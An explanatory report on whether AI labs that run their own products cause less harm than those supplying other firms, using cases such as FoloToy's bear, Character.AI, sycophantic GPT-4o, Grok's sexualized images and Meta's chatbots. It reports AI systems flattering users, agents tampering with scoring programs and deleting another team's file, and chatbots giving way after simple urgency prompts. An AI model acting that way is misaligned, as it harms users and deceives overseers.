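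Harding reports that by December 12, PIRG had retested Kumma and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy credits stricter limits on topics and new safeguards that users can't change. It also says that its toys don't rely on any single model provider by default.

In March 2026 it was still unclear whether FoloToy had access to OpenAI's service. FoloToy claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the toymaker's access remained revoked. Landymore considers three explanations: FoloToy's claim could be false, it could have opened a new account under another name, or it could be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. GPT-5.1 isn't an open-weight model, so in the third case FoloToy would be misnaming the model it uses.

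### What an integrated toymaker would have known

OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. FoloToy knew it was selling to families with children, who might well talk to a bear for an hour. A company that trained the model and made the toy would have known both facts before the bear went on sale, and a few long test conversations would probably have exposed the problem without any records of real children.

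But FoloToy could have run the same tests. OpenAI's statement was public, and the researchers found the failures with an ordinary bear from FoloToy's website. A company that made both the model and the toy would have had less excuse for missing them, but finding them didn't require information that only OpenAI had.

Owning the product would have made more difference to the repair. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and promoted it as a safer model, but Kumma still ran GPT-4o by default in November. A lab can change the default model in its own app overnight, while a deployer has to test the new model in its product and may put that off. Landymore suspects the switch to GPT-5.1 accounted for most of FoloToy's overhaul. If he is right, the most important fix was available as soon as OpenAI released a safer model, but FoloToy adopted it only after a scandal.

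OpenAI could also have noticed the problem itself if the bear's requests came through its API. It told Veltman (2025), in *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, that its rules apply to every API developer and that it monitors and enforces them. Yet it announced the suspension only after PIRG published its results. OpenAI's public statements don't show whether its monitoring missed these conversations or flagged them and nobody acted in time.

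An integrated lab might not have sold the bear. OpenAI hasn't released a chatbot for children under 13, and the first products from its partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, will be for families and older customers. So OpenAI excluded young children from the products it ran or helped to develop, while toymakers used its models in toys for them. This fits the claim that a lab is more careful with its own products. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI avoided this market because US rules on children's privacy put duties on the company that offers an online product to children.

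More monitoring would also have created a risk for children. To catch a toy bear giving dangerous answers, a lab has to collect and search some of its conversations. A toy that sends every conversation to one company gives that company a large collection of children's voices, and Murray and colleagues warn that criminals could use these recordings to imitate a child.

### What the ban achieved

OpenAI's suspension cut FoloToy off from only one supplier. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, already worked with other companies' models, including one from Mistral that had given instructions for lighting a match. If Kumma did switch from OpenAI's models to Coze, the ban may have left OpenAI knowing less about what the bear told children and unable to improve it.

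Kumma behaved better in December. But within two weeks FoloToy had faced worldwide publicity, lost its access to OpenAI, stopped its own sales, and changed its safeguards and probably its model. The retest can't separate the effects of these events. FoloToy says it chose to pause sales, and bad publicity alone might have led to the same changes.

A ban is a stronger threat when switching labs is hard, for example if the developer has fine-tuned its current lab's model and spent months testing it. It would also be stronger if labs told each other which developers they had banned. When a developer can sign up with only an email address and a credit card, even the lab that issued the ban may struggle to enforce it.

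A lab can refuse to take part in a harm without preventing it, whether the product is its own or a customer's. A single owner could have taken the bear off the market or shut down the service that lets it talk. That would protect the bear's users, but a family could still buy a different toy. Likewise, a person banned from ChatGPT can open another chatbot.

### Voting questions through two channels

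The FoloToy case can't show how the same model would have behaved in a toy made by OpenAI. A test of voting information before the US midterms comes closer to comparing two channels of one lab.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the test for NPR. The consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and two AI features of Google Search. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

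Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. If that explained the errors, it would be direct evidence that the lab's own app is safer than its API. But the nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

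That comparison is the most relevant evidence because the developer and the questions were the same and only the channel differed. It suggests that any extra safeguards in Claude's app did little to make answers about voting more accurate. But the nonprofit called the comparison internal, so outsiders can't check how many questions it covered or how close the "comparable" results were. Both sides also had a reason to favor their own account, since Anthropic was defending its product and the nonprofit its method.

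An app may also help users in ways that aren't measured by a test that grades only the accuracy of the answer's text. For example, the app can show a link to an official election site next to a wrong answer, which might save a voter from missing a deadline.

The same doubt applies to an earlier test. In 2024, election officials and other experts rated half of the answers from five leading models as inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) explains that the researchers used developer interfaces (APIs), which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Testers often prefer APIs because they can send many questions automatically, so published error rates may describe a version of the model that few voters use.

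Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, though it also develops its own. Copilot's error rate was about two and a half times ChatGPT's, which again suggests that the lab that trained the model built the better product. But the two services may have used different models and search engines, and Microsoft, unlike a small deployer, has money for testing. Claude did worse than both, even though Anthropic trains Claude and runs the app.

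NPR also tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok by posing as a liberal and a conservative voter in New York and asking which candidates to choose. All five chatbots refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, all except Gemini gave both voters lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to get a particular response and didn't reflect normal use. Even so, all five companies train the models behind their chatbots, and a very simple trick got past the safeguards of four.

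### When the deployer knows more

Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains aren't harmful in themselves, because they cut costs and let each organization specialize. A specialist may know its users far better than the lab does. In the painkiller example, the lab's general chatbot has only the information the mother types, while a children's clinic that built its own app could look up the patient's age and weight and calculate the dose with a fixed formula instead of relying on the model.

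PIRG's tests show how much such product decisions can matter. At least three of the four toys seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's models, yet they behaved very differently. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, refused most of the dangerous questions and kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, forgot almost everything between prompts, so it was a duller companion, but nobody could lead it gradually toward an unsuitable topic. Both toys let the researchers set the child's age to five, while Kumma had no age setting.

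An AI lab couldn't reasonably make a model forgetful for every customer just because forgetfulness suits a toy, so somebody has to make that choice in the product. A lab that runs its own products could hire people who understand children, but it would need similar experts for medicine, law and every other field it entered.

Specialists don't always use what they know. The toy Miko 3, with its age setting at five, told researchers that matches might be in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Miko 3 and two other toys on accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and found 27% of the answers unsuitable for children.

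Better information doesn't guarantee that a lab will act, either. In the painkiller example, the lab expected to lose $30,000 from the dosing error, half the cost of the tests. Suppose it learns from its records that the error is 50% more likely than it had thought. Its expected loss rises to $45,000, so it still won't pay for the tests. It would pay only if it learned that the error was more than twice as likely as it had thought. If it learned that the error was less likely, it would have even less reason to act.

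A company can also use what it sees in its own product to get people to use it more. Miko's maker controls the robot's design and gives children "gems" for playing with it every day. When a researcher asked the robot how it would feel if he left, it said it would be very sad.

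## Does having a brand at stake make a firm more careful?

A lab that finds dangerous answers in its own app still needs a reason to pay to fix them. Legal liability gives it one, but only if victims are likely to sue and win. A damaged reputation can cost a company money much sooner, because customers can leave without proving anything.

### A penalty without a court

Customers usually can't tell how safe a product is before they buy it, so they rely on their own experience, what friends tell them and the news. They also tend to assume that a company takes similar care with everything it sells, so one serious failure can reduce sales of all its products.

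Suppose a company sells ten products under one name, and each brings in $10 million a year. One of them injures somebody, and the news reports it. Sales of that product fall by half and sales of the other nine fall by 5%, so the company loses $5 million on the product that failed and $4.5 million on the rest. A company that sold only the failed product would lose $5 million. The company with the shared name has nearly twice as much to lose from the same injury, so it should be willing to spend more on preventing it.

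Now suppose the company lets an independent firm, a franchisee, run the failed product under the famous name. The franchisee loses $5 million, and the other users of the name together lose the remaining $4.5 million. The franchisee gets the full benefit of customers' trust in the name but pays only about half the cost of damaging it.

A lab can lose even less if it supplies the model for another firm's product and the public doesn't know it. If the lab's fees are a fifth of the product's sales, and a failure cuts those sales from $10 million to $5 million, the lab loses $1 million. It may recover some of that if customers switch to a rival app that runs on the same model. The app's maker can change labs, but the public can't avoid a lab without knowing which products use its model.

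The public sometimes learns which company supplied the model in a product. OpenAI got bad publicity from the FoloToy bear, a toy it didn't make, but only because PIRG had reported which model the toy used.

Lost sales are also a poor measure of harm. They depend on how many people hear about a failure and how much it bothers them. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may do more damage to its maker's reputation than one that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice. And a firm with few customers has few sales to lose, much as a firm with few assets can't pay damages.

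### Company-owned and franchised restaurants

Restaurants are a good test of these ideas because the same chain often owns some branches and franchises others. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) uses 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, taking off five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet.

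Until 1998, customers hardly ever saw these scores. The county didn't fine restaurants for violations and closed them only in extreme cases, so a dirty restaurant had little to fear from inspectors. In January 1998, two months after a television exposé, the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

Before the cards, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than similar independent restaurants in the same area. Franchised branches scored 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones, or 0.7 points when Jin and Leslie allowed for differences between the ten largest chains. This gap between franchised and company-owned branches was 4.9 points at Burger King. After the cards, it shrank to 0.1 points there and became negligible across all chains.

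Jin and Leslie see this as evidence of free-riding. Branches of the same chain should face the same cleaning costs whoever owns them. But customers couldn't tell franchised branches from company-owned ones, so a franchisee could save money on cleaning and rely on the chain's name to bring people in. Franchisees lost that advantage when customers could see each branch's grade.

The evidence for free-riding is weaker than the evidence that belonging to a chain makes restaurants cleaner. In one of the stricter comparisons, the gap between franchised and company-owned restaurants is no longer statistically significant. Among restaurants that changed ownership before the cards, the 34 that went from franchised to company-owned improved from an average of 79.6 to 80.9, as the theory predicts, but the 20 that went the other way improved more, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners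 of either kind tend to make improvements at first. Scores also became more similar after the cards, which could have narrowed the gap even if free-riding hadn't changed.

The gap, if it is real, is smaller than the number of points a restaurant loses for a dirty toilet. The average score for all restaurants rose by almost 13 points after the county introduced grade cards, from 76.8 to 89.6. Part of that rise may reflect changes the county made to its scoring rules during the period, but showing customers the grades seems to have improved hygiene far more than company ownership did.

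Caring about its reputation may not be enough to make a firm more careful, either. Food Manufacturing's *Who Owns That Restaurant?* describes a study of 1,492 fast-food restaurants in the southeastern United States. Family-owned franchises had more health violations than the others. The researchers had expected them to have fewer, because family businesses often put their reputation ahead of quick profits.

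A franchisee trades under the chain's name, but most AI deployers use their own name and many don't mention the lab. The restaurant study therefore applies best to products whose makers advertise the model inside, as Alilo did with its talking rabbit. When the lab's name doesn't appear, the lab can instead free-ride on the deployer's good name.

### The chatbot Google didn't release

In 2019 or 2020, Google engineer Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot in his spare time at work. Google called it Meena at first and later developed it into LaMDA. De Freitas's colleague Noam Shazeer joined the project, and the chatbot became very popular inside the company.

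Megan Garcia, who later sued Google and Character Technologies, alleges that two Google engineers wanted to release a chatbot to the public and that Google refused in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. According to her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into the chatbot's words. Contrary Research's *Character.AI* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, still personally asked the two engineers to stay.

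They left in November 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or characters that users invent. Shazeer told the investor Sarah Wang, whose firm had backed the start-up, that he left because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" (Shazeer and Wang, 2023, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*). He said they started with companions because a chatbot doctor must not give false information and so would take longer to launch, whereas a chatbot friend is entertainment and benefits from being able to make things up.

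Character.AI opened to the public about a year after its founding. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In May 2023 Google began supplying it with computing power and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III

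Sewell Setzer III, Garcia's son, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He died by suicide in February 2024.

Garcia alleges that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, grew attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app. According to the complaint, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024.

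In August 2024, six months after his death, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a license to Character.AI's technology and brought back Shazeer and De Freitas. Most of the start-up's staff stayed, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*.

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Google replied that it hadn't made or distributed the app. In May 2025 the judge allowed much of the case to continue, including a claim against Google as the maker of a component. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

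In October 2025, with more families suing and the Federal Trade Commission investigating chatbots' effects on children, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and start checking ages. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. They didn't disclose the terms, the court filings contain no admission of liability, and no jury heard the evidence. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

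### Did the brand move the risk to a smaller firm?

The case seems to show a famous company holding back a risky product and a start-up with less to lose then releasing something similar. To see why the two might decide differently, suppose a chatbot would add $500 million to its owner's value but has a 10% chance of causing a scandal. If the scandal would wipe 1% off the value of a company worth $1 trillion, that company's expected loss from a scandal is $1 billion, which is more than the chatbot would add, so it doesn't release it. A start-up worth $100 million can lose at most $600 million, its whole value with the chatbot included, so its expected loss is at most $60 million and it releases the chatbot.

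Neither calculation includes the harm to users. A firm with a large brand might hold back a harmless chatbot because it could embarrass the firm, and release a harmful one because nobody was likely to trace the harm back to it.

Shazeer's remark fits this account, but he was explaining his own departure to an investor, and "fun" products are not necessarily dangerous. If Google's stated reasons were its real ones, it held the chatbot back out of concern for users as well as its reputation. But Google later supplied computing power to the start-up and took a financial stake in it, which makes it harder to believe that those reasons were the whole explanation.

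The two engineers left even though Pichai tried to keep them, so Google may not have planned to move the risk elsewhere, as some chemical companies may have done with hazardous work. The separate company also didn't completely protect Google's name. Families sued Google along with Character.AI, and headlines about the settlement and the bankruptcy mentioned both companies.

Character.AI did have much less money than Google. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December it announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a license to some of its technology, though a court still has to approve both sales (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A large jury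 award against Character.AI alone could easily have exceeded what it could pay.

The bankruptcy is weak evidence that customers punished the company, though. Character.AI blamed legal and regulatory pressure as well as operating problems, but it had been losing money all along. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its total revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). After more than a year of news about the lawsuits, it still had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's January 2026 complaint against the company.

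Reputation is a weak check on this kind of product because the users most at risk may also be the most eager to use it. Garcia alleges that her son upgraded to the $9.99 monthly subscription while his mental health was getting worse. If so, his upgrade would have looked like customer satisfaction in the company's sales figures.

The founders' careers don't seem to have suffered much either. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models and then moved to OpenAI in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

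### The start-up was integrated too

Character.AI trained its own models, so the case does not contrast a careful integrated lab with a careless deployer. Shazeer said in September 2023 that the model the company was then using had cost about $2 million in computing to train the year before. He called the business a "full stack company" and said this let it change every layer of the product and learn from its users' data.

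Character.AI kept to this approach until August 2024, so it was an integrated lab the whole time Setzer used the app. That month it announced that it would make more use of other developers' models alongside its own (quoted in Willison, 2024). By 2026 it was adapting open-weight models instead of building new ones from scratch.

Garcia's complaint suggests that the model was first built at Google, which would make Google partly responsible for the technology. Even if that is true, Character.AI controlled both the model it offered and the app, so it had the information and control that are supposed to make an integrated lab safer.

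Google would also have been integrated if it had released its chatbot. Both companies could train a model and run the product, so integration can't explain why Google held back and the other company went ahead. They differed in size, in how much existing business they had to protect, and perhaps in how much risk their leaders were willing to take. The case offers some support for the idea that a valuable brand makes a company cautious, but it doesn't support the same claim about integration.

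Character.AI's own history supports the same conclusion. It accepted teenagers when it relied on its own models, and barred them from open-ended chats after it had begun to use other companies' models. Pressure from lawsuits and regulators is a much more likely explanation for that change than the company becoming less integrated, and it would have faced that pressure whichever models it used.

### When a rival goes first

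A valuable brand may stop restraining a company once a competitor has released the same kind of product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had declined to release less than two years earlier.

Waiting had become more expensive for Google, though its brand was no less valuable than before. In the example above, the large company expects to lose $1 billion in a scandal and gain $500 million from the chatbot, so releasing it would cost $500 million overall. But if customers are leaving for a rival's chatbot and staying out would cost $2 billion, the company does better by releasing its own, even though it still expects to lose $1 billion in a scandal.

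The risk to the brand was real. After an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Some of that fall probably reflected doubts that Google could keep up with its rivals. The mistake hurt nobody, which is another sign that such losses are only loosely related to harm. Google still opened Bard to users six weeks later.

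Microsoft was in an even greater hurry. It added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days users published long conversations in which the chatbot declared its love for them or threatened them. The embarrassment led Microsoft to quickly limit each conversation to five turns, but the risk of embarrassment hadn't delayed the launch.

Competition didn't remove all of Google's caution. Google at first limited Bard to adults, made people join a waiting list and labeled the chatbot an experiment, while Character.AI's app was rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. Concern for its brand may still have affected how Google released Bard, even though that concern no longer affected the decision to release a chatbot. But Bard was a general assistant and Character.AI sold companionship, so the difference in age limits may also reflect the customers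 each company wanted.

Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI resulted partly from the same race. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google brought Shazeer back after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had let him leave in 2021 rather than release his chatbot.

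## Have labs that run their own products caused less harm?

Google, Meta and xAI all released their own chatbots once ChatGPT had made it commercially risky to wait. Three of the best-known failures happened in products that OpenAI, xAI and Meta ran themselves, which counts against the idea that owning a product makes a lab careful.

The public knows about these cases because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often integrated labs cause harm. They are more useful for finding out what each company knew beforehand, what it stood to gain by carrying on, and how much outside pressure it took to change the product.

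### ChatGPT and flattery

In April 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

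OpenAI refines a model by scoring its answers and training it to write more like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, its published rules for its models discouraged it, and some expert testers felt the new version was slightly off. But none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns. The New York Times later reported that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to the chatbot daily.

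OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it could tell from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch. Users had complained loudly, but no court or regulator had intervened.

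Of the three cases, this one best supports the idea that owning the product helps, because OpenAI could find and fix the problem without relying on a customer. But owning ChatGPT also gave OpenAI the clicks that helped make the model sycophantic.

Restoring the old version didn't address all the alleged harm, because some of the worst involved earlier versions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI had removed safeguards over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, includes the same claim from a reviewer. OpenAI answered in court that Raine had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It introduced parental controls in September, the month after the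 suit.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California in early November. The plaintiffs want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and to alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

Many customers wanted the opposite of what the plaintiffs wanted. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. It didn't permanently withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. The subscribers asking for GPT-4o might have cancelled, and they may have included the people it was most likely to hurt.

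### The states sue OpenAI

In December 2025, a group of 42 states wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI, warning them to protect vulnerable users. Six months later, the group subpoenaed OpenAI. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the states were investigating ChatGPT's agreeable tone, its memory of past conversations, and the features that keep people using it.

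Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and releasing a product they knew was harmful. The state's attorney general said they had "chosen profit over public safety" (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)). The complaint cites OpenAI's valuation, which rose from about $17 billion around ChatGPT's launch to more than $850 billion in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The valuation shows how much the company had to gain from growth, but it isn't evidence that anyone overrode a particular safety concern to achieve that growth.

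Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They argue that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits and parental controls, in August, two months after Florida sued (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

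In response to the subpoena, OpenAI also said it predicts users' ages and doesn't allow advertising aimed at children, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). These are real safeguards, and the states still have to prove their claims.

### Grok and pictures of real people

Grok is even more closely integrated than ChatGPT, because its developer, xAI, also owns X, the social network where Grok answers people in public. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any photo posted on the site. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

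xAI had good reason to expect this. In August 2025 it had released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter for The Verge soon got topless videos of Taylor Swift from it without asking for nudity. xAI's own rules banned pornographic images of real people, so it had identified the danger but hadn't built a product that prevented it.

xAI was also trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and having fewer restrictions was part of Grok's appeal. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had pressed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, and that the company had loosened its limits on sexual material.

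X first responded by warning users that anyone who made illegal images with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded them. Musk said he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. On January 9, X restricted image requests on its network to paying subscribers, which gave people a reason to subscribe. Five days later, it blocked everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator had opened an investigation.

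Because xAI owned everything, it could make that change within days of deciding to. But most of the victims were third parties. A woman whose photo Grok altered might never have used Grok, so she might have had no subscription to cancel, while the user who asked for the picture got what he wanted. In the Future of Life Institute's index, a reviewer criticized xAI for the "mass generation" of sexual images of children, and the company got an F for current harms.

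### Meta's chatbots and minors

Meta put chatbots, including ones that play characters, into apps that many teenagers already used. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for what the chatbots could say allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so Meta can't have missed this behavior for lack of monitoring.

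Meta confirmed that the document was real. It said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The Wall Street Journal had reported four months earlier that Meta's employees had warned about its chatbots' sexual role-play with minors. According to the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, felt the company had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, didn't want to miss out on chatbots too, and pushed for looser limits to make them more engaging. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards and called the newspaper's tests manufactured, but it blocked sexual role-play with its main chatbot for accounts registered to minors.

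Meta also made later changes under pressure. At the end of August 2025, during a Senate inquiry, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico about children's safety on its platforms, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

One of the index's reviewers cites a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, separately from the chatbot incidents. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are relying on the same kind of consumer-protection claim, which had won $942 million from Meta by then. Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, so $942 million is less than two days of its revenue.

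### Why a safeguard can cost an integrated lab more

Only one change in these three cases, the reversal of the GPT-4o update, clearly came before a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a reporter's questions. The timing doesn't prove that pressure caused the others, since a tool such as age prediction takes months to build and may already have been in development. Small deployers can be just as slow. FoloToy also acted only after researchers had published what its talking bear told children.

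But some users liked the flattery, the altered photos and the romantic conversations, so in all three cases removing them meant that people would use the product less. An integrated lab bears more of the consequences of harm than a lab that only sells the model, but it also collects all of the revenue from use.

The rule for when a safeguard pays therefore needs another term. Earlier, a firm took a step if the harm it would save itself, *s* × *p* × *H*, was greater than the cost of the step, *c*. If the step also reduces the firm's revenue by *L*, the firm takes it only when

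*s* × *p* × *H* > *c* + *L*

Suppose a lab can train its model to flatter people less and to end very long conversations. This costs $1 million a year and prevents $30 million of expected harm. But people use the chatbot less, so the product loses $20 million in revenue.

| How the lab earns money | Cost of the change | Revenue the lab loses | Share of the harm it must bear for the change to pay |
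|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model for a flat fee | $1 million | None | 3% |
| Sells the model per request, for a fifth of the product's revenue | $1 million | $4 million | 17% |
| Runs the product itself | $1 million | $20 million | 70% |

An integrated lab that expected to bear half of the harm would leave the model alone. A lab that sold the model for a flat fee would make the change even if it expected to bear only a twentieth of the harm. (The figures are made up, and they ignore the computing costs that the lab saves when people use the product less.)

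In practice the gap is probably smaller. Labs usually charge API customers by use, so they too earn more from longer conversations. A flat fee protects a lab only until the contract comes up for renewal. At that point, a deployer whose app has lost $20 million in revenue will want to pay less or switch to a more agreeable model.

An integrated lab's incentives also depend on how it makes money. If the chatbot is funded by advertising, each extra minute of use can bring in revenue. If it is funded by subscriptions, an extra minute only adds to the lab's computing costs, and revenue depends on whether customers renew. A subscription business should therefore have less incentive to keep people chatting, but it still has a reason to keep a flattering chatbot if flattered customers are less likely to cancel.

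Some safeguards should increase use. Users don't want the wrong dose of a painkiller, so correcting the dose should make an app more popular, and *L* is then negative. OpenAI may have reversed its update so quickly partly because many users found the flattery ridiculous. Integration should reduce harm most when users notice and dislike a fault, and least when they enjoy the harmful feature or it hurts somebody else.

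The evidence that this motive shaped the companies' decisions is mixed. OpenAI said it launched the update because of positive signals from users. This is fairly direct evidence, although OpenAI didn't say it was trying to increase use. For xAI and Meta, the evidence comes mainly from journalists' accounts of events inside the companies, and Meta disputes the accounts about it.

### Comparing the labs' scores

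If integration strongly affected safety, comparisons between companies might show it. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- |
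| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

All nine companies run their own chatbot, so none is purely a model seller. Mistral probably comes closest, and it finished last, with no published safety framework and poor results on safety benchmarks. That looks bad for model sellers, but xAI, which owns the model, the chatbot and the social network, also got an F for current harms. Anthropic came first, although it earns most of its revenue from metered use, much of it in other companies' products. Meta is one of the most integrated companies in the table, and its grade for current harms is lower than those of Z.ai and Alibaba.

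Cohere, probably closer still to a pure model seller, isn't in the index at all.

A low score can also mean a company publishes little. The institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and Mistral didn't answer its survey. The grade for current harms combines benchmark results with privacy, military work and the handling of past incidents, so it doesn't measure how many people were hurt. Google's record on current harms includes lawsuits over Character.AI, an app Google didn't run.

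The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures behavior directly. One of its tests gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

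Agents from integrated labs had both the lowest and the highest cheating rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%. Product ownership doesn't explain the gap of more than 50 percentage points between the two Gemini models, since both come from the same company.

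Four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as makers of such models. Nvidia is the most interesting because it mainly sells chips and has no chatbot to rival ChatGPT, but one company can't represent all model sellers. Faisal's account doesn't name Mistral or Cohere.

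Small differences in these scores mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were reading. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

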